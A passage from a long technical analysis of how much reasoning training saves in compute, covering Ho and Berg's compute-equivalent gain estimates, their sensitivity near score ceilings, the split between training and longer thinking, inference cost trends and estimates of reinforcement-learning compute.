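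Ho and Berg's figure was 9. To get 9 from the same two scores, b has to be about 1.3, more than twice the slope across developers. (They used Epoch AI's own test results, so the slope of their curve was probably a little different.)

The trend across developers mixes efficient ones with inefficient ones. An inefficient developer that uses a lot of compute adds a low score at the right-hand end of the plot, which flattens the curve and inflates the gain. The GPT series avoids this problem because it comes from one developer, but the later GPT models also used newer methods, which makes that curve steeper. Under the definition, the slope should come from one developer training models of several sizes in the same way, but no such curve exists for GPT-4o.

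The GPT curve also has few points. Epoch AI's table of GPQA results lists six versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but gives a compute figure only for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The 90% interval for that figure runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of more than five. The table lists GPT-4o's compute as unknown, so Ho and Berg must have relied on an estimate, and the CEG is sensitive to that estimate.

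A curve through just two models, GPT-4 at 33% and GPT-4o at 49%, shows how the estimate depends on GPT-4o's compute, ignoring the guessing rate. If GPT-4o used twice GPT-4's compute, the slope is 2.2 and o1's score of 77% gives a CEG of about 4. If GPT-4o used five times as much, the slope is 0.96 and the CEG is about 20. A larger base model increases the estimated gain because the same improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o then took more compute.

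The curve method can give unrealistic estimates when the slope is nearly flat. Davidson and colleagues tried it on Minerva, the mathematics model that surprised forecasters in 2022. The version with 8 billion parameters beat an ordinary PaLM model with 540 billion on MATH, which gives a lower bound of 67 for the CEG. A straight line fitted to the PaLM scores gave 1,700, and the estimate rose to 1.2 million when Minerva also took the most common of many answers. Davidson and colleagues called some of these values implausibly high and noted that a high CEG may only mean that extra compute raises the score very little.

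### Scores near the ceiling

Compute estimates read off the S-curve are least reliable near the top, where the curve is almost flat. The table shows the CEG for a base model that scores 50%, at each of the two slopes from the example.

| Score of the reasoning model | Log-odds rise by 1 per tenfold increase | Log-odds rise by 0.5 per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 12.5 | 157 |
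| 90% | 157 | 24,800 |
| 95% | 880 | 774,000 |
| 98% | 7,800 | 61 million |

With the steeper slope, raising the score from 75% to 77% increases the CEG from 12.5 to 16. Raising it from 95% to 97% increases the CEG from 880 to about 3,000.

Small errors in o1's MATH score have a large effect on its estimated CEG because the score is close to the maximum. o1 scored 94.8% on the full MATH test, compared with 60.3% for GPT-4o, which gives a CEG of about 300 if the slope is 1. If o1's true score were two percentage points lower, the CEG would be about 140, and if it were two points higher, about 980. The problem is smaller for GPQA, where o1 scored well below the maximum.

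The estimate also depends on the ceiling, the highest score the curve allows. If 3% of the questions have wrong answer keys, a perfect model would score about 97%. With the steeper slope, a score of 95% would then correspond to about 6,300 times the compute of a model at 50%, instead of 880 times with a ceiling of 100%. A model that scored above 97% by luck would have no compute equivalent, because the curve never goes that high.

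Large efficiency gains also correspond to ordinary training runs that nobody could carry out. Ho and Berg acknowledged that there isn't enough text for an ordinary pre-training run many orders of magnitude larger than that of Grok 4, one of the largest models at the time. Llama 3.1-405B, for example, was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. When a developer divides compute efficiently between model size and data, the amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute would need ten times the text, or 156 trillion tokens. Developers could generate some of that text with other models, but Ho and Berg thought this would probably change the scaling curve.

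For gains in the hundreds, C* is only another way to express how far the reasoning model is above the curve. It is not a prediction of what would happen if a developer used that much compute for ordinary pre-training.

### Which way the errors push

Some of the weaknesses make the gain look too small. Ho and Berg singled out their failure to separate improvements in pre-training from the effect of compute. Suppose that log-odds rise by 0.5 per tenfold increase in compute when methods stay the same, but that each tenfold increase in the GPT series also came with methods 3.2 times as efficient. Effective compute then grew 32-fold, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude, for each tenfold increase in actual compute, so the fitted slope is 0.75 (1.5 × 0.5). A reasoning model that gains 0.5 in log-odds has a true CEG of 10, but the fitted curve gives 4.6.

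A base model that has already learned to reason causes a similar error. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share their pre-training, but DeepSeek partly trained V3 on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, built on an older base model. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit of reasoning training, which a comparison with R1 would miss. R1 also learned from worked examples, which one might not want to count as reasoning training. Ho and Berg made no estimate for this pair, mainly because there were too few DeepSeek models to fit a good curve.

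Other errors make the gain look too large. If the base model is better than its compute would suggest, the formula counts that advantage as part of the gain from reasoning. Suppose the curve predicts 50% for GPT-4o's compute, but GPT-4o scores 54%. The extra 4 points correspond to a compute factor of 1.4 if the slope is 1, and 2.1 if it is 0.5. Because C* is divided by GPT-4o's actual compute, the CEG includes this factor, even though GPT-4o has no reasoning training.

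A wrong guess about the base model can have the same effect. Ho and Berg considered GPT-4o and o3 their most speculative pairing, since OpenAI may have built o3 on the newer GPT-4.1. In that case, the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 would count as a gain from reasoning. In his 2026 overview for Epoch AI, Ho also sees some chance that o3 was trained partly on the outputs of GPT-4.5, a much larger model whose compute isn't included in the calculation.

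The Claude pair also has this weakness. The two models came out four months apart, and Anthropic may have improved more than the reasoning in that time. One estimate in Ho's overview is that better methods reduce the pre-training compute needed for a given result threefold each year, which is a factor of 1.4 over four months. Ho's own guess of tenfold a year for all of training would give a factor of 2.2, though that guess already includes progress in reasoning.

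Leaving out the compute used for reasoning training also raises the figure, but only slightly for these early models. Ho and Berg thought that the reasoning models used less than 20% more training compute than their base models, so including the extra compute would lower a gain of 9 to no less than 7.5. Longer answers contribute more to the result, and accounted for roughly half of it for the Claude models.

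Contamination, where test questions or their answers leak into the training data, could bias the CEG in either direction. If only the reasoning model has seen the questions, its score and the CEG are too high. If the newer ordinary models have seen them and the older ones haven't, the curve is too steep and the CEG is too low.

These errors don't predictably cancel out. Changing only the curve moved the GPQA result from 9 to more than 100, a much larger change than any plausible correction for the compute used in reasoning training would make. The estimates are better evidence that early reasoning models gained a lot on these three tests than that the gain was close to 10.

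### Later estimates and open models

Epoch AI does not seem to have replaced the 2025 figure. Ho's overview still lists a roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models, and Ho says there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. The main estimate Ho knows of for yearly progress in post-training is threefold, from Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic called the estimate informal and gave no reasoning.

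Ho describes a related calculation for gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The model used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored much higher on MMLU. On a curve fitted to OpenAI's non-reasoning models, the difference corresponds to efficiency improving by a factor of two to five each year, or 32 to about 3,100 over five years. Reasoning training is only one of many changes between the two models, so this calculation can't serve as a new estimate of the gain from reasoning training.

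A better estimate would start from models whose developers have published how they made both the base and reasoning versions. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one such family. Its 32-billion-parameter base model has a reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, and a 7-billion-parameter version, RL-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Outsiders can trace the models' reasoning back to the training data, so they can look for leaked test questions and don't have to guess which base model each reasoning model came from. But calculating a CEG also requires a curve, and two model sizes give only a two-point line, like the one through GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

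In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of each of five Qwen2.5 base models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained one version on a larger model's plain answers and the other on that same model's answers to the same questions with its reasoning included. The two versions differ only in the kind of answer they were trained on, though this method is imitation rather than the reinforcement learning behind o1.

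Their results allow a rough estimate of the CEG. On open-ended mathematics problems, the reasoning version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 43.7%. The plain versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters scored 39.9% and 45.0%, so a plain model would need about 5.6 billion parameters to match it. If all sizes saw the same amount of text in pre-training, compute is proportional to the number of parameters, and the gain is 5.6/1.5, or about 3.8. On general multiple-choice questions, the reasoning version of the smallest model scored 6 points lower than the plain version, so the gain was less than 1.

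Boizard and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion when they compared models by the compute used for the extra training. Reasoning answers are 5 to 20 times as long, so training on them takes more compute. On general multiple-choice questions, a plain 7-billion-parameter model matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model with a fifth of the extra training compute. Such ratios hold only if pre-training is excluded, since the larger model would have taken more compute to pre-train. A developer choosing among finished base models can ignore pre-training compute, but Ho and Berg's question was about pre-training, so the two results don't contradict each other.

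The most controlled experiment so far uses chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and applied reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. They knew how much compute each stage used, and tried 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning.

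Reinforcement learning greatly increased the share of chess puzzles that models solved in one attempt, but did much less for the share they solved at least once in 16 attempts. For the larger models, the 16-attempt share stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell, and spending the same compute on more pre-training often helped more. The CEG of reinforcement learning for those models would be close to 1 if measured by 16 attempts, but it is clearly higher if measured by one. Small models solving chess puzzles are very different from o1, but the same choice of measure arises with any benchmark. Ho and Berg's figure of 10 is for average accuracy, not the best of many attempts.

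## How much of the gain comes from longer thinking

Ho and Berg's tenfold gain is based on the compute used to train models and excludes the compute used to answer questions. Two models with the same training compute are therefore treated as using equal compute, even if one generates a few hundred tokens per question and the other generates tens of thousands. In this section, reaching a score "earlier" means reaching it with less total compute, including both training and answering.

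In tests by Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied 3.7's output by another 10 to 20, making it 20 to 60 times as long as 3.5's. If the two models have the same number of parameters, inference compute per answer rose by about that factor, while training compute probably rose by less than 20%.

### Two estimates of the split

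Ho and Berg found that training and longer thinking contributed roughly equal factors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain. They isolated the effect of longer thinking by dividing the model's gain with extended thinking by its gain without it. For example, if the gain were 10 with extended thinking and 3.2 without, training would contribute a factor of 3.2 and longer thinking a factor of 10/3.2, or about 3.1.

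In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, attributes most of the gain to longer chains of thought. He had calculated the shares in an earlier analysis by plotting 3.7's scores against the logarithm of its average answer length. The scores lay close to a straight line, which he used to estimate what 3.7 would score at 3.5's answer length. The difference between that estimate and 3.5's actual score is the gain from training at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

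| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The choice of models can't explain the disagreement. Both analyses compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet, and both use Epoch AI's data. But they differ in two other ways. Ord measured the gain in percentage points, while Ho and Berg measured it in equivalent training compute. They also drew the line between training and thinking in different places. Without extended thinking, 3.7 still wrote 2 to 3 times as much as 3.5. Ho and Berg's calculation credits the benefit of that extra length to training, and Ord's credits it to length. (Ho and Berg acknowledged that this made their split uncertain.)

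A rough calculation shows how much each difference matters. On an S-curve, equivalent compute grows by a constant factor for each unit of log-odds, so training's share of the log-odds is also its share of the gain in Ho and Berg's unit. The conversion needs starting scores. Suppose that 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% on GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5 and 8% on Mock AIME, and that 3.7's longest answers were 30 times as long as 3.5's on every test. Training's share of the total gain is then:

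| How the share is calculated | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length, in points | 38% | 18% | 8% |
| Equal length, in equivalent compute | 33% | 13% | 17% |
| Extra length without extended thinking credited to training, in points | 50–58% | 34–44% | 27–38% |
| The same, in equivalent compute | 45–53% | 26–34% | 41–52% |

The last row is close to Ho and Berg's even split on two of the three tests. Changing only the unit moves training's share by 4 to 9 points, and on GPQA and MATH it moves the share further from one half. Crediting the extra length to training moves the share by 12 to 30 points. The choice of unit therefore explains a small part of the disagreement, and what each analysis counted as training explains more of it.

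Gains can be measured in percentage points or in halvings of the error rate, and neither unit is correct for every purpose. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that measures of the same ability can lead to opposite conclusions if one has an upper limit and the other does not. Raising a score from 90% to 95% adds 5 points and raising it from 95% to 97.5% adds only 2.5, yet both steps halve the errors. They estimate that under a standard scaling law each halving takes roughly 90 times the training compute. A user who can tolerate some mistakes may care about the points, while someone who needs a very reliable system may care more about the halvings.

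The equal-length rows are more useful for judging efficiency. If the total compute-equivalent gain is 10 and training's share is a third, the gain at equal answer length is 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. With a share of 13%, it is about 1.3. Under these assumptions, most of the tenfold saving in training compute disappears if the reasoning model has to answer as briefly as the ordinary one. Ord's straight line is a simplification, especially near 0% and 100%, but he found that training still contributed less than longer thinking when he allowed for an S-curve.

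Reasoning training also matters. Ord credits it with making chains about 30 times as long productive. The original GPT-4 gained little from longer chains, so letting an ordinary model write more would not have produced the same improvement. Because the two causes work together, any division of the gain between them is partly a matter of convention. But the division does separate the compute a developer uses once for training from the compute used for every answer.

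### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

Researchers knew before the first reasoning models that a developer could use less compute in training by using more on each answer, or the reverse. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) examined five techniques and estimated how much of one kind of compute can replace the other at the same performance.

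The simplest technique is to change the size of the model. Replacing parameters and training tokens with training compute, TC, and inference compute per token, IC, turns the formula for loss from Hoffmann and colleagues into

L = E + A(IC/2)^(−a) + B(TC/(3·IC))^(−b)

A smaller model lowers inference compute (IC), which makes the second term larger. To keep the loss the same, the developer has to shrink the third term by training on more text. With the measured constants, this can cut inference compute about fivefold but takes about 16 times the training compute, which may be worthwhile for a model with many users. The reverse trade isn't possible, because a developer who already uses the least possible training compute for a given loss can't reduce it further by changing the model's size.

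Repeated attempts do allow savings in training. AlphaCode, a program-writing system, could match a version trained with ten times the compute by using about 30 times as much inference compute. The exchange works well only if something can cheaply pick out a correct answer from the others. Villalobos and Atkinson's overall estimates depend on the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Training compute saved | Extra inference compute per answer |
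|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Tasks that need reasoning in steps or divide into easier parts | 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1 million times |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits the first row, with a gain of about 10 and answers 20 to 60 times as long. So a tenfold gain in training compute is not by itself evidence that a reasoning model uses total compute better than older techniques did. But the 2023 estimates are rough, and Villalobos and Atkinson had no measured exchange rate for chain-of-thought prompting, the technique most like reasoning training.

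A newer check gives a similar rate. In August 2026 a fellow at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared groups of models with different amounts of training compute. One group had about a tenth of the other's compute and needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while the other needed 111,300. The fellow's post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but these token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

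The difference in compute is even smaller, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If both groups had divided their training compute efficiently between model size and data, the weaker models would have about a third as many parameters and would use about 4.5 times the inference compute (14/3.2), not 14 times. This is an illustration, since developers often train smaller models on extra text, and the groups contain models of different ages.

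Longer answers help only up to a point. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested 19 open models and estimated the FLOP that each used per question. Some models with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched models with more than 30 billion by reasoning for longer, and still used less compute. But accuracy levelled off on every test. It levelled off below 10^16 FLOP per question on the two easiest, GSM8K and a selection of MATH problems, and at much higher compute on harder tests such as the 2025 AIME and GPQA Diamond. Nearly all the models (97%) also used more compute on questions they got wrong than on those they got right, so much of the extra compute did not lead to correct answers.

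Larger models use more compute per token, and they don't necessarily make up for it by writing less. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models trained on R1's outputs, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four kinds of simple problem. The larger models could solve harder problems, such as adding up much longer lists of numbers, but on the problems they solved, they used about as many tokens as the smaller models.

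Developers can also increase reasoning training, but Ord argues that it is a poor substitute for longer answers. In the charts from OpenAI's o1 announcement, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raises the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reasoning-training compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%, which is half as much in log-odds. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reasoning training. Ord found the same pattern in o3, which improved from about 26% to 88% as its reasoning training grew 10,000-fold.

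*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) replies that these slopes rest on a few points from two early models. OpenAI had also left the numbers off the horizontal axes, although Ord points to a later version of the chart that shows the relative scale. Epoch AI's better objection is that training methods improve. In one experiment at much smaller scale, each tenfold increase in compute raised scores more than twice as much with a newer reinforcement learning method as with the one DeepSeek used for R1. The 10,000-fold figure may therefore apply to little beyond the methods of 2024.

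### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

OpenAI's December 2024 results for o3 on ARC-AGI show why a score should be reported with its price. OpenAI ran the model at a low and a high compute setting. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure from ARC Prize of about $3,000 per task for the high setting. The first estimate for the low setting was $20. The price per task thus differed by a factor of about 150 for the same trained model, but a comparison by training compute would treat the two results as equally expensive.

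Even these prices were uncertain. Ord (2025) reported in a thread on X the following April that ARC Prize had raised its estimate for the low setting from $20 to $200 per task. He presumed that the estimate for the high setting had risen in proportion, to $30,000, but this was not a published figure. Ord presented the change as an answer to people who had told him that o3's price would soon come down. It is weak evidence against their prediction, because it corrected an estimate of what one run cost and did not track prices over time.

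Giving both models the same number of tokens can make a comparison fairer. Tokens are easy to count, but one token from a large model takes more compute than one from a small model. Measuring FLOP per answer would fix this, and Prucs and colleagues could estimate it for open models. Outsiders can't estimate it for most commercial models, because developers don't publish the number of parameters.

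Price per task is easier to find and matters more to a buyer, but it also includes the seller's profit margin and the cost of hardware. Gundlach and colleagues try to remove both. On Mock AIME, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 11.7 a year across all models, but by only 4.7 among open-weight models, which any company can run and sell. They attribute this difference to competition. Adjusting for cheaper hardware lowers the open-weight figure to 3.3, their estimate of the improvement from better methods.

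Comparing models at a single budget can still mislead, whichever unit the budget is in. If one model is better with short answers and the other with long ones, which one scores higher depends on the budget. The most informative comparison plots each model's score across a range of budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute plotted such curves in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They let models work on each problem far beyond the usual limits, shortened the record of earlier work when it grew too long, and let models answer more than once.

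| Benchmark | Usual limit in tokens | Extended limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
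| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, mostly because they could solve harder problems and did so more reliably. A test with a tight budget can therefore understate the gap between a new generation and the old one. It would also make a long-thinking model appear to use little compute for its score, without showing what the model could do with more.

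These gains are upper estimates for a user who has to pick one answer. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct, and in half of the runs they told the model whether each one was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 points without it. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, and the average gain on it varied widely between models.

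### Whether the extra cost lasts

Ord is concerned that inference costs recur with each use. He estimates that the first reasoning models cost about 1.01 times as much to train in total as their base models, but 30 times as much to use at full strength.

Epoch AI agrees that the gains from reasoning training come largely from longer outputs, but disputes that models will always need outputs this long. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million, roughly a ninefold drop. Because GPT-5.2 costs more per token, the cost of reaching that score fell only threefold. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to a little over fivefold in a year, at the lower end of Epoch AI's general estimate of 5 to 10 times a year.

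Such falls have several causes. Developers can train a small model on a large one's reasoning, or train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Better software and hardware also lower the cost of each token. But some of the decline may be an artefact of the tests. Epoch AI notes that small models trained on a larger model's output do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere, and that models below a certain size probably can't handle general work at all.

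If costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, that decline would cancel a thirtyfold increase in about one and a half to two years. But the price of an ordinary model's answer falls over the same period, so a user who doesn't need the higher score would still save money by choosing the ordinary model.

Gundlach and colleagues tested the trend on a much larger set of prices, from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer. For the models with the best score at their price, the cost of a fixed score fell as follows:

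| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The interval for SWE-bench Verified includes 1, so its data are compatible with no fall in cost. The rate of decline also depends on the score. On GPQA Diamond, cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7 for the lowest. High scores had only recently become possible, so their cost may have had more room to fall.

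Other estimates are higher. The fellow at MIRI found that the cost of reaching a given level on a combined index from the firm Artificial Analysis fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Weighting the levels by how precisely their trends were known gave a factor of 32,000, largely because o1 was so expensive when it first reached one of them. Without that level, the weighted factor was 27. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives half the weight in its estimate of efficiency progress to a lower figure, the factor of 3.2 a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for better methods on GPQA Diamond.

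Although the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, as models grew and reasoned at greater length. This can happen even when the price per token falls. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next record takes a hundred times as many, it costs ten times as much as the previous one.

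Epoch AI and Ord are therefore mostly describing different buyers. Someone who needs last year's best result can now get it for a fraction of the price, while someone who always wants the current best pays more each year. Before Epoch AI's post, Ord had predicted in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that growing inference costs would limit what developers can serve and users can afford, and he expected developers to return partly to pre-training as a result. Another participant described an OpenAI argument that the value of better models is also growing exponentially, and asked whether there was any evidence of how that value changes with ability. If OpenAI is right, higher costs need not deter users. Ord called his own data on the cost of long tasks weak.

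Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress came from higher spending. They fitted log-odds against date, then repeated the fit with the cost of running the benchmark held constant. On GPQA Diamond, this lowered the estimated rate of progress among the best-value models from 1.30 log-odds units a year to 0.68, so about half of the progress was associated with higher spending. On Mock AIME, the rate fell only from 2.6 to 2.2.

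This is compatible with Ord's finding that longer thinking mattered most on Mock AIME, although the two results seem to conflict. In Gundlach and colleagues' fit, the same percentage increase in spending goes with a gain in log-odds more than twice as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond, which is consistent with Ord's finding. But spending among the best-value models rose about four times as fast on GPQA Diamond. Extra thinking was therefore very effective on Mock AIME at any given time, even though later models needed little extra money to improve on it.

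The estimate of one half is uncertain. When Gundlach and colleagues looked only at the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant made no difference to the trend. Seven models are too few to separate the effect of spending from the effect of time, because spending rose over time.

### How the number of queries changes the result

A tenfold gain in training compute can make a reasoning model much cheaper or much more expensive overall. Suppose a developer needs a certain score and can reach it in two ways:

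- An ordinary model with 630 billion parameters, which takes 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train and answers in 1,000 tokens.
- A reasoning model with 200 billion parameters, which takes 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, with reasoning training included, and answers in 30,000 tokens.

The ordinary model has ten times the pre-training compute, in line with the estimated gain, and the reasoning model's total includes 20% extra for reasoning training. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, an answer takes 1.26 × 10^15 FLOP from the ordinary model and 1.2 × 10^16 from the reasoning model. The reasoning model's answers are 30 times as long but need only 9.5 times the compute, because the model is smaller. The totals, in units of 10^26 FLOP, are:

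| Queries over the model's lifetime | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 billion | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 33 billion | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 100 billion | 5.3 | 12.5 |
| 1 trillion | 16.6 | 120.5 |

The reasoning model saves 3.52 × 10^26 FLOP in training but uses about 1.07 × 10^16 FLOP more per answer, so the totals are equal after about 33 billion queries. A service with 100 million queries a day would reach that number in eleven months. A laboratory that wanted the model for its own research might never reach it. This matches what Villalobos and Atkinson expected in 2023, that developers would keep inference compute low in the models they offer to the public and could run more capable versions that use more compute at a small scale.

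The result changes if only some questions need long thinking. Suppose the reasoning model uses 30,000 tokens for one question in ten and 1,000 for the rest. Its average answer is then 3,900 tokens, and it uses less total compute than the ordinary model until about 1.2 trillion queries. If better training brought the average below 3,150 tokens, each answer would take less compute than the ordinary model's, and the reasoning model would use less total compute at any number of queries.

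## What counts as training compute

The last comparison assumed that reasoning training adds 20% to a model's training compute. That is a reasonable upper estimate for the first reasoning models, but developers soon increased reasoning training tenfold and then went further, so the addition may no longer be small. In this section, "earlier" means at less training compute. Training compute includes reasoning training but not the compute used to answer users' questions.

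### The parts of a training total

A full count of a reasoning model's training could include:

- Pre-training, at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.
- The answers that the model writes during reinforcement learning, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.
- The updates made from those answers. The model processes each answer again and adjusts its parameters, which takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, as in pre-training.
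- Synthetic data, such as worked solutions that another model writes for the new one to imitate.
- Experiments, failed runs and models that the developer never releases.

Published figures for training compute cover different stages of training. Ho and Berg's tenfold gain covers only pre-training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) counts both the pre-training and post-training of the released model. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, has estimated the compute used in the reinforcement learning stage alone.

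| | Ho and Berg | You | Denain and Wu's final runs | A company's R&D spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Answers written during reinforcement learning | no | mostly | yes | yes |
| Updates from those answers | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Synthetic data | no | no | no | yes |
| Experiments and failed runs | no | no | no | yes |

Under the European Union's guidelines, training compute includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, according to the news site PPC Land. A harder case is a small model that learns from a large model's output, since one could argue that the total should include the compute used to train the large model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises this question but doesn't answer it.

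### Estimates for the early reasoning models

Josh You collected the public evidence in May 2025. When OpenAI announced o3, it showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute, with the final o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters didn't say which kind of compute they meant. Josh You thinks it was almost certainly reasoning training alone, because the first version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25%. A model with that little pre-training would hardly have solved any of the problems.

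The chart gives only a ratio, so for an absolute amount You relied on DeepSeek-R1, whose scores were close to o1's. His colleague Ege Erdil had estimated that R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. That FLOP count is about 20% of the compute used to pre-train R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3. It seems to cover both generating the answers and updating the model, since 8 FLOP × 37 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens comes to 5.9 × 10^23.

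DeepSeek's description of R1-Zero implies a much smaller number. Even if all 5.3 million training answers had reached the length limit then in force, the total would be about 210 billion tokens, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about 2% of pre-training. R1 was a separate model with its own reinforcement learning, but that training would have needed more than nine times as much compute as R1-Zero's to reach Erdil's figure.

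*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's share at 3.75%, based on 100,000 hours of processor time. A share of processor time can be higher than a share of FLOP because chips do less arithmetic per hour while a model is writing answers. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training, but 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, or 1% to 10% in their appendix. With a share of 2%, Ho and Berg's gain of 9 on GPQA Diamond falls only to 8.8.

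Two other models used even less in proportion. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 processor hours of reinforcement learning, or about 10^23 FLOP, which is less than 1% of the pre-training of Llama 3.1-405B, the model it came from. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 answers per problem. At about 10,000 tokens per answer, a length You read off a graph, that makes 460 million tokens and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 0.01% of its pre-training. (You counted only the updates here, but adding the answers would raise the figure by just a third.)

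Both models scored well, and Llama-Nemotron was comparable to R1 and o1. But Nvidia's model had first learned from reasoning written by R1, and Microsoft's from reasoning written by o3-mini. The two models' compute totals leave out the reasoning training of R1 and o3-mini, so they don't measure how much compute it takes to develop reasoning ability for the first time.

### The forecast of a slowdown

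The compute used for reasoning training grew tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. Josh You reasoned that this pace could last only while reasoning training was a small part of total training compute. If the largest training runs initially used less than a thousand times as much compute, reasoning training might catch up within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute overall, which was increasing about fourfold a year. He added that progress in reasoning models might then slow down too.

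xAI reached that point within two months, on Ord's reading of a chart shown at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, which puts its reinforcement learning at about the same compute as its pre-training. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this level but were probably close. He also inferred another tenfold increase in compute from o3 to GPT-5, because o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two tests. Better training methods could also explain that difference, so it is weak evidence about compute.

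No leading developer has published a figure for 2026 that would settle the question, but spending gives a rough limit. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $6.8 billion in compute spending on research and development, and about a tenth of that $5 billion on the final runs of released models. If OpenAI divides its 2026 spending the same way, about $3.5 billion would go to final runs. At $2 per processor hour and 30% of an H100 chip's peak speed, that would pay for about 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

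If o3 used 6 × 10^24 FLOP for reasoning training, ten times Erdil's figure for R1, then tenfold growth every four months from April 2025 would have brought this to 2 × 10^29 by October 2026, a hundred times what the budget covers. If o3 used only a tenth as much, the result would still be ten times too high. Newer chips give more FLOP per dollar, but they seem unlikely to close a gap of that size. The growth in compute has therefore very probably slowed, as You predicted, though nobody outside the companies can say when.

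The possible slowdown has not appeared. Reasoning models kept gaining about 14 ECI points a year up to September 2026. You had allowed for this, because better data and algorithms might have driven most of the earlier improvement.

### The net gain when reasoning training grows

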